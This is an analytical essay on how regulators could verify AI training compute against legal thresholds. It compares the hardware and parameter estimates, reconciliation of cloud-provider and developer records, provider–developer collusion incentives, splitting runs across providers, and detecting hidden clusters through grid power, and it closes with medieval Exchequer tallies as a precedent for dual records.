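*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips and *L* is the number of seconds they ran. *H* is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *U* is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. *N* × *L* is the total chip time in seconds, so a verifier can replace it with the matched chip-hours multiplied by 3,600.

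In the earlier example, the provider recorded 108.0 million chip-hours. Suppose the chips are Nvidia H100s, for which the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second:

108.0 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 3.85 × 10²⁶

This is the ceiling because it assumes every chip ran at full speed for all 90 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips would have performed about 1.54 × 10²⁶ operations. Using the adjusted total of 107.1 million chip-hours would lower both results by less than 1%.

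The ceiling also depends on the number format. The peak of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers. According to Erben and colleagues, chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers have started to use for training. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so the ceiling for 8-bit training would be about 7.7 × 10²⁶. A verifier that does not know the format should use the higher speed. At that speed, a developer with fewer than 14 million H100 chip-hours could not have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations on those chips. If the verifier knows that all the work was in 16-bit, that threshold rises to 28 million chip-hours.

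Utilisation is much harder to estimate than chip time. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for training language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. In the example, that range gives a total of 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the total passes 10²⁶ at 26% utilisation. The 0.2 million chip-hours that the two firms could not explain amount to about 7 × 10²³ operations even at full speed. That is less than a fifth of the effect of changing utilisation by one percentage point, so checking the hours further would barely narrow the estimate.

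The Commission's examples rely on an assumed utilisation. For one language model, the Commission took the developer's published total of 370,000 H100 hours, assumed 50% utilisation, and estimated about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That estimate is precise enough to show that the model is far below 10²⁵, but for a model near a threshold, a similar assumption could determine whether the estimate falls above or below it.

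The formula can also be used to check published figures. At 34% of this peak speed, 60,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, compared with 10²⁶ in the estimate quoted earlier. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 38,000 chips for the same period, or 83 million chip-hours rather than 130 million.

### Estimating from the model

The parameter method uses the model's size and training data:

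*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training, and *D* is the number of tokens it processes. For each token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) then takes about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

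The developer in the example declares one training run, of a model with 400 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 400 × 10⁹ × 35 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²⁵

*D* counts a token every time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so *D* is about 10 trillion. Reporting only the size of the dataset would have understated the compute by a factor of 164.

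The formula is an approximation that leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another, which takes more work as texts get longer. The omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ with a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

A much larger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so *P* should include only these active parameters. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion for each token, its training would have taken 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ instead of well above it. The AI Office's draft *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) specified active parameters. The final guidelines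 offer the formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, developers multiply the number of passes by the operations in each. This should give much the same answer, but a verifier would need to know how the model works as well as its advertised size.

The developer reports both *P* and *D*. If the true number of tokens were 42 trillion, the total would be just over 10²⁶. At 40% utilisation, that run would need about 71 million chip-hours, compared with 59 million for the declared run. Both are well below the 108.0 million that the provider supplied.

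### Why the estimates disagree

After reconciliation, the two firms' chip-hours differ by only 0.2%, but the two estimates of compute, 1.54 × 10²⁶ and 8.4 × 10²⁵, differ by a factor of 1.8. The American states' threshold of 10²⁶ lies between them.

The matched chip-hours are consistent with three explanations, so they do not show that anyone has lied. The declared run may have achieved 40% utilisation, leaving 49 million chip-hours for other work. It may have occupied all the chips and achieved only 22% utilisation, which is low but within the usual range. Or the developer may have declared too little.

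Part of the difficulty is that chips may save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them for the backward pass. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The declared run would then involve about 1.12 × 10²⁶ operations, although training required only 8.4 × 10²⁵. The run would therefore exceed 10²⁶ only if the repeated operations count.

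Engineers therefore distinguish two kinds of utilisation. Model utilisation counts only the operations the model needs, while hardware utilisation counts every operation the chip performs. If the declared run achieved a model utilisation of 40% and repeated the whole forward pass, its hardware utilisation was about 53%. The Commission's formula refers only to "GPU utilisation", but model utilisation fits better because the guidelines leave out repeated calculations. A provider that measures how busy its chips are will get something closer to hardware utilisation. The verifier needs to know how much the developer recomputed to convert one into the other.

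The source of the utilisation figure matters too. Developers normally calculate model utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second and the size of the model. Over a whole run, this amounts to:

*U* = 6 × *P* × *D* ÷ (*N* × *L* × *H*)

Putting this *U* into the hardware formula cancels out the chip terms and leaves 6 × *P* × *D*. The two methods will then agree exactly, even if the developer has made up *P* or *D*. A verifier that wants an independent check must get its utilisation figure elsewhere, for example from similar runs or the provider's measurements.

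Matched chip-hours still make a false declaration harder to sustain. Without them, a developer that understated its tokens could also understate its chip time to keep the figures consistent. If the provider's record establishes the chip time, the developer has to report a lower utilisation or say what else the chips were used for, and the verifier can question either answer.

### How large a gap is suspicious

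Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work that found a maximum difference of about a factor of two, but the standard deviation suggests that some pairs differ by more. These developers chose to publish their details, so the comparison mainly shows how large honest errors can be, and the factor of 1.8 in the example would not be unusual among them.

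They consider a gap implausible if the two figures differ by more than tenfold. With a hardware estimate of 1.54 × 10²⁶ operations, the developer would fail this test only by declaring less than about 1.5 × 10²⁵. The test could expose a developer that hid almost an entire training run, but it would miss the probably more tempting lie of declaring 9 × 10²⁵ operations after using 1.2 × 10²⁶.

The Commission's 30% margin applies to a developer's own estimate, not to the gap between the results of different methods. A declaration of 8.4 × 10²⁵ is accurate enough if the true figure is between 5.9 × 10²⁵ and 1.09 × 10²⁶. The Commission allows this margin partly because a developer may have to estimate before training has finished. In its draft, the AI Office allowed less, presuming approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%.

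Erben and colleagues propose combining the two estimates by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives more weight to the lower estimate. In the example, the geometric mean is 1.14 × 10²⁶ and the harmonic mean is 1.09 × 10²⁶, so both put the model above the threshold. But the hardware estimate covers everything the developer did with the chips, while the parameter estimate covers one run, so their average doesn't measure either quantity. Even when both estimates cover the same run, the developer can lower the average with a false declaration. Declaring 6.5 × 10²⁵ would bring the geometric mean down to 10²⁶. The verifier would do better to find out why the estimates differ than to average them.

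### Accounting for the remaining chip time

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to check whether declared work accounts for the total. They are meant for agreements between states that may try to deceive each other. The verifier uses them after checking the declared work, for instance by rerunning parts of it.

Option A assumes that the developer used its chips efficiently. The verifier divides the declared operations by the number a chip could perform in an hour at a high model utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the declared run accounts for 47.2 million chip-hours, and the developer has to explain the other 60.8 million. The verifier chooses a high utilisation because a developer could otherwise claim to be less efficient than it was and use the spare hours for a secret run.

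This can raise false alarms. If the developer hid nothing but achieved only 40% utilisation, its run took 59.0 million chip-hours, and 11.8 million of them would appear unexplained. At 50% utilisation, those 11.8 million chip-hours are enough for 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the EU threshold. The paper suggests using the best utilisation that developers can achieve in practice, and helping less efficient developers reach it.

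Under Option B, the verifier estimates how many operations the hardware performed from physical measurements such as power draw. It then allows a limited number of hardware operations for each operation the model needed. The strictest limit is one, which leaves no room for recomputation, so a developer that repeated the whole forward pass would have 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations to explain. Raising the limit to 1.33 would remove that false alarm, but a developer that did not recompute could hide 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations of other work. The verifier could instead forbid developers from exceeding the limit, though a limit of one would ban recomputation and make training considerably less efficient.

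Option C starts from chip-hours again, but counts an hour as explained only if measurements such as power use or data traffic match what would be expected from the declared work. It could complement Option A, because a change that made training unexpectedly efficient might also change these measurements. Options A and B do not combine well for training, because A assumes the highest achievable model utilisation while B, at its strictest, assumes no recomputation.

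Option A is the practical choice for a verifier that has only matched records and a declaration it has checked, because the other two options need measurements from inside the data centre.

### Which work counts

Suppose the developer explains all the remaining chip time, and its chips achieved 40% model utilisation throughout. The verifier still has to decide which work to include in the new model's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, with a few exemptions. The Commission's guidelines include less. The table applies both methods to an invented breakdown of the developer's compute, in units of 10²⁵ operations.

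| Work | Compute | Counted by Casper and colleagues | Counted by the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Failed runs and experiments | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Training a "teacher" model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Serving older models to users | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15.4 | 12.8 | 9.7 |

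Only one of the two sets of rules puts the model above 10²⁶. Casper and colleagues would also count recomputation, which could add 2.8 for the declared run alone. The developer's declaration of 8.4 is too low under either set of rules, but it is within 30% of the Commission's total. But a developer that knowingly left out its reinforcement learning and synthetic data could hardly call the result its best judgement.

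Casper and colleagues want a broad count because developers can exploit a narrow one by moving work outside the definition. They are most concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The new model may need little compute because the developer has already used that compute to train the teacher. Their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which made its V3 model partly by distilling its R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 leaves out R1's training.

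Casper and colleagues criticise 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, for leaving out the teacher's training. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting it. The final guidelines, however, exempt the teacher (or "parent") models used in distillation, as well as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The loophole that Casper and colleagues most wanted to close is therefore still open in the EU.

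There are reasons to leave some of this work out. Erben and colleagues would exclude failed runs and experiments because these add to the developer's general knowledge, much as earlier published research does. They also point out that nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher model's training compute carries over into the quality of the data it produces. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research is a grey area, but consider teacher models and data preparation integral to the final model.

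A broad rule is more practical for a verifier with matching ledgers because the provider's record already includes failed runs and teacher models trained on its chips. Under a narrow rule, the verifier has to subtract their compute, relying mainly on the project field in the developer's own record. A developer close to the threshold would have an incentive to label part of its main run as an experiment.

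Synthetic data can add more compute than its place in the table suggests. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. In the earlier example, where a developer keeps ten of 100 samples, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, if the samples are equally long and the generating model is the same size as the one being trained. The Commission counts all 260. Erben and colleagues would count only the 60 if the data could be reused to train other models, although they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

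The Commission's guidelines exempt the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free, open resources, but suggest an exception for anything the developer released recently, perhaps in the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model or dataset and then use it without counting the compute. The Commission's exemption has no such exception.

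Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, and producing those attempts takes compute. Erben and colleagues would count this compute when the attempts depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model. They give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. By contrast, tuning the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model, so including the tuning is unlikely to affect whether the model crosses a compute threshold.

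Combining models can change the total even more. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models that each took 10²⁵ operations, the Commission would count the sum, 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest, 10²⁵, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, and that regulators might then have to add up the totals.

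The two groups also disagree about exempting safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers are not penalised for them. The developer would have to give an auditable reason why the work did not also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training and capability training are often hard to separate.

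To make these choices visible, Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report in which the developer describes each activity, shows how it calculated the compute and justifies any exemption. A verifier could compare the items with the projects in the developer's chip-hour record and apply whichever legal definition it needed. It should add up the compute for each activity rather than the totals for each model, to avoid double counting. If one teacher model helped train five others, a broad rule would include the teacher's compute in all five totals, and their sum could exceed the compute the chips performed.

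## What can go wrong even when the two records agree?

Agreement between two records is good evidence when the firms keeping them want different answers, as they do over an invoice. At $2 per chip-hour, a dispute over 25 million chip-hours is worth $50 million, which the provider can gain only at the developer's expense. The two firms' interests may not conflict when the records are used to check a regulatory threshold. The developer wants a low figure because a high one brings legal duties, but a provider that has already been paid may not care which figure the verifier sees. It may even prefer the low one if it owns part of the developer or wants to keep it as a customer.

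### When a provider gains from helping

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, borrows a simple condition from a textbook on verification. A rational firm cheats only if

*P* < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

where *P* is the chance of getting caught. Below that level, the expected gain from cheating is larger than the expected penalty.

In an invented example, a developer would save $40 million if its model appeared to stay below a threshold, and would lose $60 million if caught. The developer profits on average from cheating if the chance of detection is below 40%. But the two records will not match unless the provider also lowers the figure in its own record, so the provider's gains and losses matter too. The table shows what the provider would gain or lose by helping, compared with refusing, in millions of dollars.

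| Provider's position | Gain if undetected | Loss if caught | Helping pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the developer and no fear of losing its business; fine of 45 | 0 | 45 | Never pays |
| Would lose a contract worth 20 in profit by refusing; no fine | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Same contract; fine of 45 | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| Owns 15% of the developer; no fine | 6 | 9 | 40% |
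| Owns 15% of the developer; fine of 45 | 6 | 54 | 10% |

A shareholder that faces no fine of its own breaks even at the same point as the developer, because it takes 15% of both the gain and the penalty. In this example the contract tempts the provider more than the shares do, so a provider that owns no part of its customer is not necessarily independent of it.

Fining the provider helps in both cases. However, no EU or US law in force appears to require the provider's record, so there is presumably no specific penalty for falsifying it. A fixed fine also deters less as the developer's potential gain grows. If staying below the threshold were worth $400 million to the developer, the shareholder facing a fine would gain from helping whenever the chance of detection was below 53%. Parshall similarly argues that inspectors need a higher chance of detection when a developer expects more from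 its model.

The example leaves out damage to the firms' reputations and the risk that an employee of either one talks. Both make helping less attractive.

### Four ways to hide the same work

The developer in the earlier example declared a training run of 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the model really took 1.2 × 10²⁶. At 40% utilisation, the undeclared part needed about 25 million chip-hours. The table shows four ways those hours could go missing, with the records in millions of chip-hours.

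| What happened | Provider's record | Developer's record | Do they match? | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone leaves the hours out | 108 | 83 | No | Not needed |
| Both firms leave them out | 83 | 83 | Yes | The site's total capacity, or an insider |
| Both record them, but the developer gives a false purpose | 108 | 108 | Yes | Measurements of what the chips were doing |
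| The work ran on other chips, which neither record covers | 108 | 108 | Yes | Other providers' records, or a search for undeclared sites |

Reconciliation detects a misstatement only when one side makes it alone. It can catch either side, so it would also expose a provider that hid a sale its customer had recorded honestly.

Matching the records cannot detect a misstatement that the cloud provider and the AI developer have agreed on, even if both firms commit to their records in advance.

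A false purpose is probably the hardest of the four to rule out, because it requires neither an accomplice nor hidden chips. Tax authorities have a similar problem when a taxpayer reports the right amount under the wrong heading. At 40% utilisation, the declared run leaves 49 million chip-hours that the developer has to explain anyway. If the developer said that 25 million of them went to serving an older model, that might look ordinary. Only the developer records what the hours were for, so the provider's count would confirm only that they existed.

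Reconciliation still has some value against a dishonest developer, who could otherwise just write down a smaller number. When the two records are compared, the developer has to recruit the provider, defend a false account of what its chips were doing, or find chips that the verifier does not know about. Recruiting the provider or finding other chips usually means that more people know about the deception.

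### Who supplies whom in late 2026

How much the verifier should worry about collusion depends on who owns the chips and who owns the developer.

Some developers train on their own chips. Heim and colleagues give Google as an example of a company that builds data centres for its own AI products, and Meta as one that supplies its computing mainly to itself. The cloud division of such a company could record the chip time it supplies and the AI division the chip time it receives, and the two logs might match. But the same management controls both divisions and can change both logs, so comparing them mostly tests whether the company's bookkeeping is consistent. The comparison may catch an honest mistake or a rogue team, but not a decision by the company to underreport its computing use.

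Heim and colleagues suggest that these companies may need whistleblower schemes, direct inspections or prudential rules of the kind regulators apply to banks. They point out that financial regulators already deal with corporations that run their own banks. They also want the law to cover internal use explicitly, so that a company cannot escape a reporting duty by not counting itself as a customer.

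Other developers rent chips from their shareholders. Amazon and Google both rent chips to Anthropic, and when it went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of their class of stock as mainly "strategic business partners". The shares carry no votes, which limits the two companies' control over Anthropic but not their financial interest in it. At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion, so a 1% rise in Anthropic's value would be worth about $1.6 billion to Amazon.

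OpenAI has similar ties. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, a strategic partnership with Amazon, and an agreement with Nvidia for computing capacity. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that providers and developers with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. They suggested extra outside scrutiny, and perhaps using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives.

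These companies' interests do not always align. Amazon and Google sell their own models, Nova and Gemini, which compete with Claude. Anthropic says in its prospectus, as Lichtenberg reports, that its cloud partners are also investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". A provider might therefore want stricter rules for a rival's model even if it owns shares in that rival. The ownership ties make agreement between the companies' records less informative, but there is no public evidence that any of them has falsified a compute record.

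The contracts also weaken the usual conflict over the invoice. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over roughly seven to ten years, even if it does not use the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Until Anthropic's spending reaches the minimum, leaving an hour off the bill need not reduce the provider's revenue. The provider then has less reason to count every hour, and a verifier can learn less from comparing chip-hours with payments. Microsoft's contract preserves more of the conflict because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, which gives Microsoft a reason to document its deliveries and Anthropic a reason to check them.

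Many of the same companies also use several providers. Anthropic lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and access to GPUs in two SpaceX clusters, in an announcement republished by GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that invests in it. Amazon remains Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner. By Sean's figures, the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are only 31% of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments for compute and infrastructure. A verifier that collected records only from those three might miss a large share of Anthropic's chip time.

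Public filings do not fill the gap. The Cape Fear Advisors newsletter article *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Google's and Amazon's filings include their Anthropic deals only within larger totals. SpaceX's prospectus does identify its cloud agreement with Anthropic, but it gives outsiders only the price, $1.25 billion a month, and not the number of chip-hours.

### Splitting work among providers

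Using several providers is normal, but a developer could also divide a training run among them so that none sees enough of it to report. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transfer into amounts too small to trigger a report.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run among providers to stay below a regulatory threshold would be difficult for the most advanced models. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If regulators set the threshold slightly above the current generation, a developer training the next one would have to divide the work among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Few companies can supply that much compute, and coordinating so many of them would be slow and conspicuous.

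The argument is weaker for models just above a threshold. To stay below 10²⁶ operations at each provider, a developer would have to split a run of 10²⁷ among more than ten providers, but a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ between only two. Coordinating separate sites may also be getting easier. In newer methods of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates only occasionally. Parshall's simulations suggest that dividing a run of 10²⁶ operations among clusters of 16 chips would raise the number of clusters needed from 124 to 131 if memory were unlimited, or to 298 with the memory limit in one proposed treaty. Nobody has published a test of these methods at the scale of the largest models, so the real overhead could be higher.

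A verifier that has every provider's records can add them up, so splitting work across providers does not defeat it. But the developer could leave a provider off its list. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method that does not rely on the developer's list. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support the largest training runs, that each provider identifies its customers, and that all providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body.

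In their method, the provider first compares each job's total compute, operations per second and speed of the links between nodes with preset levels. It classes a job as training if it exceeds all three levels, and as potentially training if it exceeds one or two. The central body then collects each customer's flagged jobs from all providers. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. It inspects the customer if the combined compute passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is enough to train a leading model within about three or four years.

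Checking computing speed as well as total compute matters because a developer could train part of a model with one provider and continue with another. Neither provider would see the full total, but each would see that the customer was computing fast enough to reach it.

Seferis and Fist argue that their method would detect every form of structuring they could identify, with one exception. If the parts of a model could train with almost no exchange of data, nothing would link the jobs. Developers might train the experts in a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end. Researchers have tried this only on models far smaller than the leading ones. Seferis and Fist reason through each scenario but do not test their method on real providers' data.

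*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. Seferis and Fist have a partial answer, since a disguise can add activity to a job but cannot reduce the compute the job needs. A large training job will therefore still look large, but so will a lot of legitimate work. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10²⁴. At peak speed, the 50,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass that level in under six hours. Nearly every large developer would constantly be running jobs that had been flagged, many of them for serving users, and someone would still have to work out which ones were training. The method is therefore more convincing as a way to find a developer's undisclosed providers than as a way to tell what the developer did with them.

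### Checking that a site's hours add up

A different check starts from the data centre instead of the customer. The declared uses of a site, including time when chips are idle or waiting for repair, should add up to its capacity, because every chip has to be accounted for in every hour. Compute accounting uses this to test whether the declarations are complete.

Suppose the provider's site has 60,000 chips, and the developer rents 50,000 of them. Over 90 days the site's capacity is 129.6 million chip-hours. The provider declares 108.0 million for the developer, 15.0 million for other customers, and 6.0 million for idle time and repairs. These add up to 129.0 million, or more than 99% of capacity.

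If the two firms agreed to record only 83.0 million chip-hours for the developer, their records would still match, but 25.6 million chip-hours at the site would be unaccounted for. To fill the gap, the provider would have to exaggerate its idle time or invent a customer. Power measurements could expose exaggerated idle time, and an invented customer would have no record of its own to match the provider's. The test therefore makes collusion harder, because the provider has to falsify its account of the whole site.

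It also gives the verifier something to compare with the records of a developer that owns its chips and so has no independent provider. The verifier has to establish for itself how many chips the developer has, since a company that understated both its chips and their use would otherwise pass. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry in which firms must report sales and transfers of advanced chips, along with spot checks of data centres.

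The completeness test does not check whether the declared uses are true. If the developer labels 25 million chip-hours of training as serving users, those hours still count towards the total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore separates the goal of checking declared work from the goal of accounting for the rest of a site's capacity.

It treats finding hidden sites as a separate goal, because the test can cover only sites the verifier knows about. A data centre missing from the verifier's list adds to neither the capacity nor the declared uses, so the totals still balance. Better technology inside the chips would not remove this limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes security hardware that could prove no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a particular set of chips, but it would prove nothing about chips outside that set.

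### Finding undeclared sites

Most proposals for finding hidden sites rely on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, supplemented by satellite images and public information. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and have many precedents, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The usefulness of interviews depends on how well those people can lie, and other countries may find it hard to verify what an intelligence agency claims to know. Erben and colleagues also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters as ways for the EU to find undeclared training runs.

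Parshall's November 2026 study looks for hidden chips through the electricity they use. It covers the United States and assumes a treaty that requires registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Satellites can readily detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, but a training run spread across many small sites is harder to find.

Even a cluster of 16 chips would stand out if it had its own electricity meter. It would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as roughly 20 American homes, and it would run day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power when they are closed. Parshall examined measurements from 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts and found only six whose demand was nearly as steady as a training cluster's.

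Utilities already apply the completeness test to electricity, since all the power that enters a line should show up on the meters. To find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, the Canadian utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimated that a typical grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a cluster of 16 chips. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

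A cluster hidden behind the meter of a factory or large office is harder to find. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip cluster. Inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. The table shows how many visits they would need each year for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years, if small clusters could also hide at much larger hosts.

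| Size of the hidden training run | Inspections per year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | About 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ operations | About 800 |

The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so it seems a determined government could catch the two larger runs. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 13 clusters of 16 chips, and catching it would take more inspections than the agency carries out now. Parshall's main estimates assume that inspectors recognise every cluster they visit, that the meter readings are trustworthy, and that nobody generates their own power off the grid. If inspectors missed some clusters, they would need more visits.

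Dividing a run among many sites also increases the number of people who know about it and could become whistleblowers. Parshall estimates that each cluster of 16 chips needs a technician's attention about once a year, and electricians, internet suppliers and the host's own staff might also notice the cluster.

Grid monitoring was designed for treaties between states and for operators willing to go to great lengths to hide. A company trying to stay below a legal threshold is more likely to leave a contract with an ordinary data centre out of its records. The data centre's customer list would reveal the omission, but a search of the grid would not, because the data centre is publicly known and its power use looks normal.

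## Who kept the second record in medieval tallies, rolls and indentures?

Medieval English kings also depended on figures from people who had reasons to misstate them. Sheriffs collected the king's revenue in the counties and customs collectors took it at the ports, mostly out of sight of the Exchequer, which received the money and audited the accounts. From the twelfth century, the Crown checked these officials' reports against second records. The person who kept the second record might be the payer, a rival official or the keeper of an archive. Some of these people had watched the transaction, while others copied an existing record.

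### The split tally

At Easter, a sheriff paid part of what he owed, but the Exchequer did not settle his account until Michaelmas, at the end of September. He needed proof of payment in the meantime, so the Exchequer gave him a tally, a notched stick that served as a receipt.

*The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, written in the late 1170s by Henry II's treasurer, Richard son of Nigel, describes how officials made a tally. The stick was as long as the span from the tip of the forefinger to the tip of the outstretched thumb. A notch as wide as the palm stood for £1,000, one as wide as the thumb for £100, and one the size of a barleycorn for £1. A penny was a single cut that removed no wood. Poole's *The Exchequer in the Twelfth Century* (1912) adds that officials cut the notches and wrote down the payer's name, then split the stick lengthwise through the notches. The payer took the thicker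 piece, called the stock, and the Exchequer kept the thinner one, called the foil.

At the audit, an official brought the foil from the treasury and compared it with the sheriff's stock. Suppose the sheriff had paid £40, recorded as two £20 notches. If he cut a third notch to claim £60, the Exchequer's half would still have two. If the Exchequer lost its half and denied the payment, the sheriff would still have his. The two halves also had to fit together, so it was hard to substitute a new piece of wood.

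Exchequer officials made both halves of the tally at the same moment, so the sheriff did not write his own account as each of two firms keeping separate ledgers would. He could check the notches before he left, and holding one half protected him afterwards.

The Exchequer also divided the work among its own staff. Mepham (1986), in *Accounting control*, quotes a description by the judge Geoffrey Gilbert, published in 1738. A teller took the money, wrote a bill for the amount and dropped the bill down a pipe to the tally court, where another official cut a tally to match. A clerk then compared the tally with his own book before it was split. Gilbert explained that one office charged a person with a debt and another took the payment, because otherwise the debtor might collude with a single office to record less than was due.

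Jenkinson (1911), in *Exchequer Tallies*, thought fraud could not succeed as long as the Exchequer did its duty. In 1297, a sheriff gave William de Brochose 60 shillings in cash to deliver to the Exchequer, along with a tally for an earlier payment. Brochose added 60 shillings' worth of notches to the tally and kept the cash. He was caught, presumably because the Exchequer's half did not have the new notches, and went to prison for a year and a day. Lost tallies were common and more of a nuisance than fraud. One person lost the same tally twice. A statute of Edward I allowed the Exchequer to issue replacements and required it to list them on a roll.

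The tally later became misleading for a different reason. From about 1320, kings who were short of cash regularly paid their creditors with tallies. The Exchequer made out a receipt to a tax collector who had not yet paid and gave it to the creditor, who had to exchange it with the collector for the money. Jenkinson gives an example from the receipt roll of 1444, which records £7 from two customs collectors at Chichester, although they had paid nothing into the Exchequer. A note in the margin shows that the money was for Lord Bourchier, who had already handed back an earlier tally, apparently because he could not collect on it.

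Stock, foil and roll would all have matched for this payment, although the money never reached the Exchequer. From about 1350 the clerks marked which receipts were real, so they were not deceiving anyone. But someone who compared only the two halves of the stick would have learned that they belonged together, not whether any money had moved.

### The Exchequer's three rolls

A tally covered one payment. The treasurer's roll, now known as the pipe roll, held the full annual account of what each sheriff owed and had paid. Since the treasurer was also responsible for the money, the king had reason to want somebody else to keep a record too.

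According to Richard, the treasurer dictated each entry to his scribe. A second scribe sat next to the first and copied the roll word for word. He worked for the chancellor, who headed the king's writing office, and the chancellor's clerk sat beside this second scribe to catch mistakes. The scribes could not erase an error, so they had to draw a thin line under it and write the correction after it. The Exchequer used sheepskin because an erasure would leave a visible mark. Once the session had closed, only the king could change the roll.

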